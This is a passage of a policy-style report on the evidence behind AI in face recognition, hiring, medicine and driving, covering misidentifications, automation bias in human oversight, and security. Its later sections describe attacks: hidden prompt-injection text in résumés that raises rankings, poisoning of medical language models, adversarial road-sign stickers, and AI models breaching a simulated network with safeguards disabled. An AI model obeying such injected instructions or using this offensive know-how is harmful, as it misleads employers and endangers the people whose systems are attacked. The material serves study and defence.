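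The best evidence about the errors of ICE's facial recognition app is a single case. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a Customs and Border Protection official's testimony that agents scanned a woman's face during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it contradicts ICE's description of the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, an excerpt from a WIRED investigation, explains that the app can only suggest records that look similar and cannot verify anyone's identity, which is a known limit of the technology and of how the app works.

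An error in immigration enforcement can be harder to correct than one in a criminal case. People arrested for a crime get a lawyer and a hearing before a judge, whereas immigration detainees have no right to a lawyer at public expense, and some face removal without seeing a judge. According to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, ICE also does not let people refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

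Officials could easily design a fair test. They could recruit several thousand volunteers, some with photographs in the databases and some without, and have agents scan them by day and by night with ordinary phones. The department could then publish how often the app named the right person, the wrong person or nobody.

### What police gain

Police say that face matching helps them identify suspects, find missing people and make arrests they would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police credits its live cameras with more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025. In 2019 New York's police requested 9,850 face searches and got about 2,500 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases. The technology can also help defendants. In 2022 a Florida man, Andrew Conlyn, escaped a charge of vehicular homicide after his lawyers used Clearview AI to find a witness.

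These numbers show that police use the technology, but not how many cases they would have solved without it. A possible match may also be wrong. Often the only evidence available is a stated purpose. For example, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, but this request does not establish that the software finds missing people.

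In 2024, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities over more than two decades. Violent crime, and homicide in particular, fell more in cities whose police had adopted face recognition. This is the best evidence that the technology benefits the public, although cities that buy it may also be improving their policing in other ways. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked face recognition to wider racial gaps in arrests.

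A large police department could get better evidence on face searches by running them in a random half of the burglaries for which it has a usable image, then comparing how many burglaries it solves and how many innocent people its officers question in each half. Face searches probably help solve serious crimes when police have a clear photograph and no other lead. The case for scanning people on the street is much weaker, because no comparable evidence exists.

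### The objection to a perfect system

EPIC and its allies would object to Mobile Fortify even if it never made a mistake. Protesters have reason to share their concern, because Bloomberg Government reports that agents use the app while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

Records collected in one setting can also affect people in another. In Maine, people who had observed ICE operations sued over the government's records on them. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, explains from the court papers that border officers can use ICE's data on a person when screening them. A person who filmed an arrest in Portland might therefore face extra questions at an airport and never find out why.

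Defenders reply that people have little privacy in a public street, where any officer may look at a face and recognise it. This has been the usual legal view, and it was reasonable when an officer could recognise only a few hundred people and there were too few officers to follow everyone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone-location records, partly because the technology had removed that practical limit. Face matching across a city's cameras could reveal much the same movements, but the Court has not decided whether the same rule applies.

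The evidence that surveillance deters lawful behaviour is mostly indirect. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013. He measured reading rather than protest, and the size of the effect on protest is unknown. But the objection to surveillance does not rest entirely on deterrence. A government that can identify all its opponents has more power over them even if they keep protesting, and it can pass that power to a successor with fewer scruples. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights counted scanning faces in public without consent among the uses of AI that affect people's rights.

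### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Government agencies can surveil people without cameras by buying records of their movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. Until recently, combining such records into a profile of each person would have taken a great many analysts, but general-purpose models can now do much of that work.

Mass surveillance using AI was part of a dispute in early 2026 between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for mass surveillance, which it regarded as already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught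 up with what AI can do with data that agencies may lawfully buy.

In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

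The department has a point that elected governments, not companies, should set such limits. But that argument works only if the government has set them, and no statute clearly forbids agencies from compiling profiles from purchased data. A supplier's terms are a poor substitute, since the department can switch to a competitor with looser ones. Accuracy played almost no part in the argument over surveillance, and neither side claimed that Claude would be too unreliable to compile the profiles.

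### Rules for a police face search

A standard could prevent most of the errors described above. It would start with a separate claim for each use, because finding a burglar from a clear photograph is a different task from identifying a stranger on a dark street. An independent laboratory would test the software on images like those police have, with a database of realistic size. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one search in 1,000 returns the wrong person, the laboratory would need to run about 3,000 searches for people who are not in the database and get no false matches. It would have to repeat the test for each main demographic group.

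The force would set its threshold from these results, and officers could not lower it to get a lead. The software would reject images that were too small, too dark or at too sharp an angle. The search would return no matches if nobody scored above the threshold.

Before an arrest, police would need evidence that does not come from the face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. A second look at the same photographs would not count. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the software's mistakes occur in difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them. A line-up built around the match would not count either, because the software picks people who resemble the culprit. Detroit accepted similar rules in 2024, when it settled with Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after a false match and a photo line-up. Maryland law also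 forbids arrests based only on a match.

Montana generally requires a warrant for a facial recognition search. A national standard could do the same, with an exception for emergencies such as an abduction, and could limit searches to serious crimes. It would also require police to log the image, threshold, candidates, officer's reason and outcome for each search. Defendants would see the log entry in their own case, and an outside auditor would publish totals showing how many arrests follow a match and how many of those turn out to be wrong. A police force that exceeded the permitted error rate would have to stop searching until it had fixed the cause.

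Mobile Fortify would currently fail on most of these points. An improved version might pass the accuracy tests, but legislatures and courts, not the standard, would still have to decide whether agents should be able to identify anyone they meet, who belongs in the database, whether police may scan a crowd at a protest, and how many solved burglaries would justify giving up anonymity in public.

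## Whether human oversight makes up for an unreliable system

In the wrongful arrests that followed a false match by face-matching software, officers could have rejected the match but did not. Nearly every rule for high-stakes AI relies on a person who can reject the system's output. Memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to provide human oversight of high-impact AI. Once its postponed duties take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems and will generally require two people to confirm a remote face match before anyone acts on it.

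Regulators also tend to ask less of a tool that only advises. Congress exempted some medical software from FDA review if a professional can check its recommendations. New York City's audit law does not cover a hiring tool whose output is just one factor among several. Such rules depend on people noticing bad advice. The main reason to doubt that they will is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

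Supporters of proof before deployment want evidence of how often the human reviewer fails, as they would for any other component. Supporters of risk management see human review as a flexible safeguard that an organisation can add to almost any system. People who prefer existing law like human review because it provides someone who can answer for a decision. Civil-rights advocates want a person to hear appeals, but many suspect that a reviewer who approves everything the system recommends mainly protects the agency using it.

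### When people do catch errors

A person can find out facts that a system was never given. A doctor can ask a patient when the headache began, and a detective can check whether a suspect was in another state. People can also explain a decision and change it on appeal. Because people and software tend to make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's.

A 2018 face-matching experiment had 184 participants, including 87 professional facial examiners, according to NIST. Combining one examiner's judgements with the leading algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the test, better than either achieved alone, according to one of the researchers in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than radiologists without it. Safety drivers have also prevented crashes. One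 of Uber's had to take control of a test car to avoid a head-on collision, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

The examiners in the 2018 experiment judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answers, which is probably the most important condition for success. Reviewers also need enough time, the skill to do the task themselves, and the authority to overrule the machine. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* proposes that a system pass a case to a person whenever its uncertainty exceeds a set limit. This would save reviewers' time for the hard cases, but like a robotaxi's fallback, it would not help when the system was confident and wrong.

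### The safety driver in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before it. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and relied on the operator to act.

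The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, and concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Uber had made the problem worse about five months before the crash by reducing the crew from two people to one. It recorded its operators on video, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision with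 the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. Uber should have expected operators' attention to wander, although streaming a show for the whole trip goes well beyond that. The crash shows that Uber was relying on a safeguard whose performance it hardly checked, though a single crash cannot show how often safety drivers fail. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

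### Colonoscopies without the software

Oversight also depends on people remaining able to do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this at four Polish clinics that began using AI software in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The paper compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all of them.

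| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found a precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. It also makes the evidence that AI helps harder to interpret. A trial that compared only the last two rows would show a gain of about 3 points with AI, even though doctors using it found no more growths than they did before AI was introduced.

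The study was not randomised, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the heavier workload may explain the result. The number of advanced growths found per colonoscopy did not fall.

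Loss of skill seems unlikely to explain so fast a change, since the doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone did not cause the drop, because the skills of such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. If AI was responsible, it more likely made the doctors less attentive. A randomised study with a steady workload could settle this, and a longer one could show whether skill fades over years.

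### Job candidates and biased advice

In hiring, a human reviewer is supposed to correct the software's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. For each of several jobs, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men had equally good résumés, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. A careful participant would reject the fifth candidate and so favour one group each time, choosing two men from it and one from the other.

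Participants favoured each group about equally often when they received no advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI moderately favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs, recommending them about 74 percent of the time, participants favoured them 75 percent of the time. When it recommended only one group, participants followed it in 85 to 91 percent of cases, whichever group that was. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it in some conditions.

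These results may exaggerate the problem. The participants were not professional recruiters, and in 15 percent of the trials they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. (The researchers excluded those trials.) The four good candidates were also equally qualified, so it was reasonable to use the advice as a tie-breaker. But professionals may not do much better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

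The experiment also shows that no recruiter, however skilled, could tell from one shortlist of three equally good candidates whether the software is biased, because the pattern appears only across many vacancies. Reviewing applications one at a time therefore cannot replace an audit of the combined results.

### How examiners treat a suggested match

Face-search software usually gives an examiner a list of the faces most similar to the one being searched for, and these are harder to tell apart than the faces of random strangers. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage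 points better.

A suggested answer also changes how people judge what they see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, some of which were already labelled as a match or a non-match. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. The volunteers still told faces apart as well as before, but a "match" label made them accept weaker evidence.

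In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a criminal and three possible matches, all of them innocent. The researchers assigned confidence scores to the three faces at random. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar, but were no more likely to identify that person as the criminal. Randomly assigned biographical details had a stronger effect. Of the people who picked someone, 51 percent chose the face that supposedly belonged to a man with similar past convictions, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Most participants failed an attention check, and none were professionals. But the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which working fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print appeared at the top of a shuffled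 list.

People who oversee an accurate system can make its results worse. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces better with a face-recognition system's help than without it, but never as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often missed its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy. A detective's agreement with a suggested match therefore adds little evidence that the match is correct.

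### What 106 experiments found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

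Whether people and AI together outperformed either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In another, people classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explaining the AI's answers and stating its confidence, two common remedies for automation bias, made no significant difference.

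This weakens the case for using human oversight to make up for an unreliable system. People correct a system best when they are better than it at the task, but in that case an organisation might do well to leave the task to them. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person made the result worse.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and later studies mostly agree with its findings. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A study of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues suggests one correction, that people who decide better than a machine may not benefit from its advice. The judge decided better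 than the risk-scoring algorithm would have alone, but seeing its scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every 100 working days. Hardly anyone can stay alert for that long. A more reliable system makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer is also less likely to notice the ones that remain.

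Time pressure can also make human oversight less reliable. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites laboratory studies in which people compared faces less accurately when they had to hurry or worked through a long session. Reading 1,000 résumés for one minute each takes nearly 17 hours. Careful oversight can therefore cost most of the money that screening software was meant to save, and an employer that bought the software to avoid this work is unlikely to pay a recruiter to do it.

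A doctor who has always worked with AI may never get enough practice to work without it, so a hospital could lose its ability to check the software as older staff retire.

The reviewer also often has no independent grounds to disagree with the system. A recruiter reads the same résumé as the software, and a detective looks at the same blurry photograph. Appeals can work better than routine review because the person who appeals can supply facts the system never had, provided they know about the decision and someone with authority listens.

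### Ben Green's argument

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a public-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies make matters worse because people cannot reliably do the oversight expected of them. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them, which reassures the public without fixing the algorithms and makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools they could not otherwise defend.

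Oversight can also shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. After the Tempe crash, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. An official who approves a faulty recommendation may likewise take the blame for a tool they did not choose and could not properly check.

One reply is that most of the evidence comes from untrained people doing unfamiliar tasks without feedback. Airlines train pilots in simulators to handle engine failures and test them regularly, and other organisations could do the same with their reviewers. Removing reviewers because they are imperfect would be rash if the agency then kept using the algorithm without them.

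Green's proposal accepts part of this reply. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He would still have the agency wait until that evidence exists, whereas supporters of risk management would usually let it start and improve the oversight as it learns. Waiting seems right where a mistake could put someone in jail, but unnecessary for a tool that sorts routine correspondence.

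### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test of human oversight is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, to the lists that face-search software produces. A hospital could plant old scans with wrong AI readings, as long as it removed them before they affected a patient. Safety drivers would have to be tested in a simulator or on a closed track.

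Catching errors is only half of the job, because reviewers can also overrule correct answers. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Reviewers catch 40 percent of them but wrongly overrule 4 percent of the 950 correct answers:

errors after review = 30 missed + 38 introduced = 68

The reviewers have increased the number of errors by more than a third. If they caught 80 percent and wrongly overruled only 1 percent, about 20 errors would remain.

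A full test would also measure how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they do worse at the end of a shift, and how well they work when the software is off. To detect bias, the tester would compare reviewers' total selections with and without the software's advice. The planted errors must be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. With one planted error in every 200 cases, ten reviewers who each check 100 cases a day would see 100 planted errors in 20 working days. If they caught 80 of the 100, their true detection rate would plausibly be between 71 and 87 percent.

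A regulator could then give a developer credit only for the oversight that such a test had demonstrated. A tool that advises doctors would qualify for lighter rules if doctors had rejected most of the mistakes planted in its advice, not merely because they were free to reject them. If reviewers failed the test, the organisation could give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still failed, the organisation would have to stop using the software or show that it was safe enough without them.

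## Whether these systems can be secured against attack

Planting known errors among real cases shows how often reviewers catch accidental mistakes, but not how often they would catch errors that someone had tried to hide. Most of the evidence in the four sectors has the same gap. For example, Waymo's crash record and the usual tests of scan-reading tools measure how well the systems perform when nobody is trying to make them fail.

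### One input in a billion

Suppose that one scan in a billion makes a scan-reading tool miss an obvious bleed. If hospitals run 10 million scans a year through the tool, they should expect one such failure a century, and few engineers would delay the product because of it. An attacker doesn't have to wait for that scan to turn up. With a copy of the software and a computer that tries 1,000 altered scans a second, a random search would take on average:

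1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

The attacker can then use the harmful scan repeatedly and share it with others, so a failure that was very unlikely to happen by chance becomes almost certain. Real searches can be much faster, because an attacker who can see the model's internal numbers can calculate which small changes push its answer the wrong way.

More random testing hardly helps. By the formula used for Waymo's mileage, 3 billion scans without a failure would show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, but a harmful scan could still exist. Evidence of security has to come from people who search for failures as an attacker would, and its strength depends on how well they search.

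### NIST's classes of attack

NIST's guide to attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies them by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Four classes matter most here:

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning means corrupting the data or the model during training.
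- Privacy attacks extract personal information from a model or its data, or copy the model itself.
- Prompt injection means giving a language model instructions that override its intended task. In the indirect form, someone hides them in a document that the model will read.

The guide is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

### Stickers on road signs

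Researchers have known for years that printed stickers can stop an image model from recognising a stop sign, but they mostly tested academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

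One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars remember a sign, once they have detected it, until they have driven past. A sticker therefore has to fool the camera at every look. If it succeeds in 90 percent of looks and the car takes 20 independent ones:

chance of hiding the sign = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent

A fake sign has to fool the camera only once. If it succeeds in just 10 percent of looks:

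chance that the car accepts the fake = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Successive looks are similar, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the memory that protects against hidden signs makes fake ones more effective.

These were driver-assistance features, not robotaxis, and the researchers designed the stickers using other, publicly available models. An attacker who bought the car and tailored the stickers to it might do better. There is no well-documented case of a crash caused by a doctored sign. The best-known field attack on robotaxis used a much simpler method: in 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

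### False medical text

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who put medical misinformation into 0.001 percent of a language model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent, but scores on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital comparing those scores could not have told the poisoned model from a clean one.

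The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of medical knowledge. It caught 92 percent of the harmful answers, but about one in five of its warnings was false.

The effect was small, and the researchers poisoned their own model, but the attack matters because it is cheap and hard to detect. Nobody seems to have documented a poisoned medical model in use, though that offers little reassurance if the usual tests would miss one.

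### Hidden text in résumés

The best evidence of real-world attacks comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés held by the recruitment-software company hireEZ. About 1 percent (roughly 2,000) contained hidden text intended to influence screening software. In more than 90 percent of these, the text only added material such as extra skills, so at most about one résumé in 1,000 tried to give the software instructions. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which has built the team's detectors into its products. The study counts attempts, so it does not show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

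In a laboratory test, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten artificial résumés with equal experience, after adding a sentence of praise or an instruction to one of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, that résumé rose about four places, which is close to the maximum because one of ten equal applicants would start on average between fifth and sixth. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose 0.6 places after praise and 2.4 after an instruction.

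The trick could also help a weaker applicant beat stronger ones. When half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, an instruction moved a less experienced applicant up 6.5 places with DeepSeek's model, roughly from eighth to first or second. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and in the equal group it almost vanished once about 80 percent used it. Both models are now well behind the best models, so the effect on current products may be smaller.

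### Open cameras and stolen faces

Flock Safety sells cameras to police and businesses. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 cameras that automatically follow people were accessible online without a password. A stranger could watch children in a playground, download 30 days of recordings and change the settings. Flock called it "an isolated configuration issue" affecting a small number of cameras, according to WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classifies it as an AI incident because the exposure itself harmed people's privacy. Security researchers found the exposed cameras, but it is not known whether anyone malicious had found them first.

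Databases of faces are another target. Some companies treat face templates as anonymous because they are only lists of numbers. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) turned templates back into realistic portraits. Other recognition systems accepted these portraits as the original person 68 to 84 percent of the time on average, even when the templates came from systems designed to protect privacy. The thresholds in this test were lenient enough to accept one stranger in a hundred, so stricter systems would reject more of the portraits.

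In 2019 hackers stole about 184,000 face images of travellers from a government subcontractor. The images came from a Customs and Border Protection trial of face recognition, and the subcontractor had copied them to its own network.

### One model in many products

A résumé screener, a hospital's note-taking tool and a police report writer may all run on the same general-purpose model. A hidden instruction that works on one may work on all three. Clinical researchers often adapt shared models because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing power, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. If someone has poisoned the shared model, every tool built on it may have the same fault.

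Suppose 100 hospitals each use a model that has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in any year. If the models are all different and fail independently, about five hospitals will have a breach in a typical year. If all 100 use the same model, there will be no breaches in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year every hospital will have a breach at once. The average number of breaches per year is the same, but in the bad year no hospital can send its patients to an unaffected neighbour. Attackers also have more reason to work on a flaw that gives them access to 100 hospitals than on one that gives them access to a single hospital.

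The closest real example was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres on the same day.

Sharing a model also has advantages, because a large developer can afford better security staff than most vendors and one repair can protect every customer. But the developer may not know whether every vendor has installed the repair. The road-sign tests suggest that using different models limits the damage from an attack, since stickers designed for one model seldom worked on another.

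### AI that breaks into networks

Attackers can also use AI to break into the computers around a system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can do this by letting them attack simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

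On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. The Zero Energy network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build and follows many recommended security practices, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results for three OpenAI models:

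| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Hospital staff watching for intruders might have stopped the models.

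Criminals can normally use these models only with safeguards in place, but they can download open-weight models and remove any safeguards. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, a hundred attempts at $168 each would cost less than $17,000, and a small clinic or police department could no longer assume it was too minor a target to be worth an expert intruder's time.

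### Ordinary failures and exotic attacks

Many security specialists think that stolen passwords and unpatched software matter far more than doctored signs or poisoned data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplied good evidence for this in November. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved was new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that several companies' AI models also got into real systems during security evaluations last summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

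The largest known incidents around AI in these sectors fit this view, since none of the intruders had to fool a model. Flock's cameras had no password. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, a chatbot system that McDonald's restaurants use for hiring, with the password "123456". They could have reached up to 64 million applicants' records. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, by using a stolen password on a login page that required no second proof of identity. They took data on about 190 million people and disrupted payments to hospitals for weeks.

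But people notice a stolen database or a frozen payment system, whereas poisoned training data may leave no visible sign, so known incidents understate how common attacks like data poisoning are. Some attacks also need no break-in. A job applicant can add hidden white text to a résumé, and better passwords will not prevent this because the employer invites strangers to submit documents.

Zero Energy is evidence against the other half of the view, that good basic security is enough. The network had much of that security, and two models still got in every time. In response, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For now, a hospital or police force with a limited budget should still spend it on passwords, updates and monitoring first. A vendor whose software reads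 documents from strangers also has to defend against prompt injection.

### Defences and their limits

The main defence against altered inputs is robustness training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. It works best against the kinds of attack the developers anticipated, and it can reduce accuracy on normal inputs. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record on a standard test with small photographs. Their model classified about 94 percent of the photographs correctly when they were unaltered and 74 percent when an attack had changed them only slightly.

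A certified bound is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter an answer. One method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability *p*, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the guarantee extends to changes of size:

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. On the usual scale, changing one pixel of a colour picture from black to white is a change of 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover that change or the larger change made by a sticker. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the model less accurate. The National Academies committee likewise found that verification methods lag far behind the models engineers use.

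Separation of privileges limits what a successful attack can achieve. A screener that cannot send email or open other applicants' files can do little damage even if a résumé misleads it. *ResumeShield* (2026) proposes keeping applicants' text apart from the model's instructions, because the attack depends on the model treating that text as an instruction. This is sensible, but the separation is not fully reliable because language models process both as text. Separation also would not stop hidden lists of skills, which are by far the most common trick. A vendor can catch those by comparing the text its software extracts with what a person would see on the page, as one of the detectors built by Zhang and colleagues does.

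Provenance checks record where data and models came from and whether anyone has altered them since. They can detect a swapped file but not a false article that was in the original collection, and billions of web pages are too many for people to read.

Patching repairs known flaws, and AI is helping developers find more of them. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Hospitals may struggle to install patches at that rate, since each one could disrupt a device that patients depend on. Patching also cannot undo some losses, such as the theft of facial data, because people cannot change their faces the way a company can reset a stolen password (*DiffMI*, 2025).

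Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from an attack on another. It works badly when victims fear lawsuits or never notice the attack. Outsiders often have to rely on journalists for information, as they did with Flock.

### Security rules in the four sectors

Medicine has the strictest American security rules. Since 2023, a company applying to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, evidence of secure design, and a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks any of these. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also asked makers of AI devices to consider poisoned data, altered inputs and stolen models. These rules don't cover decision software that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

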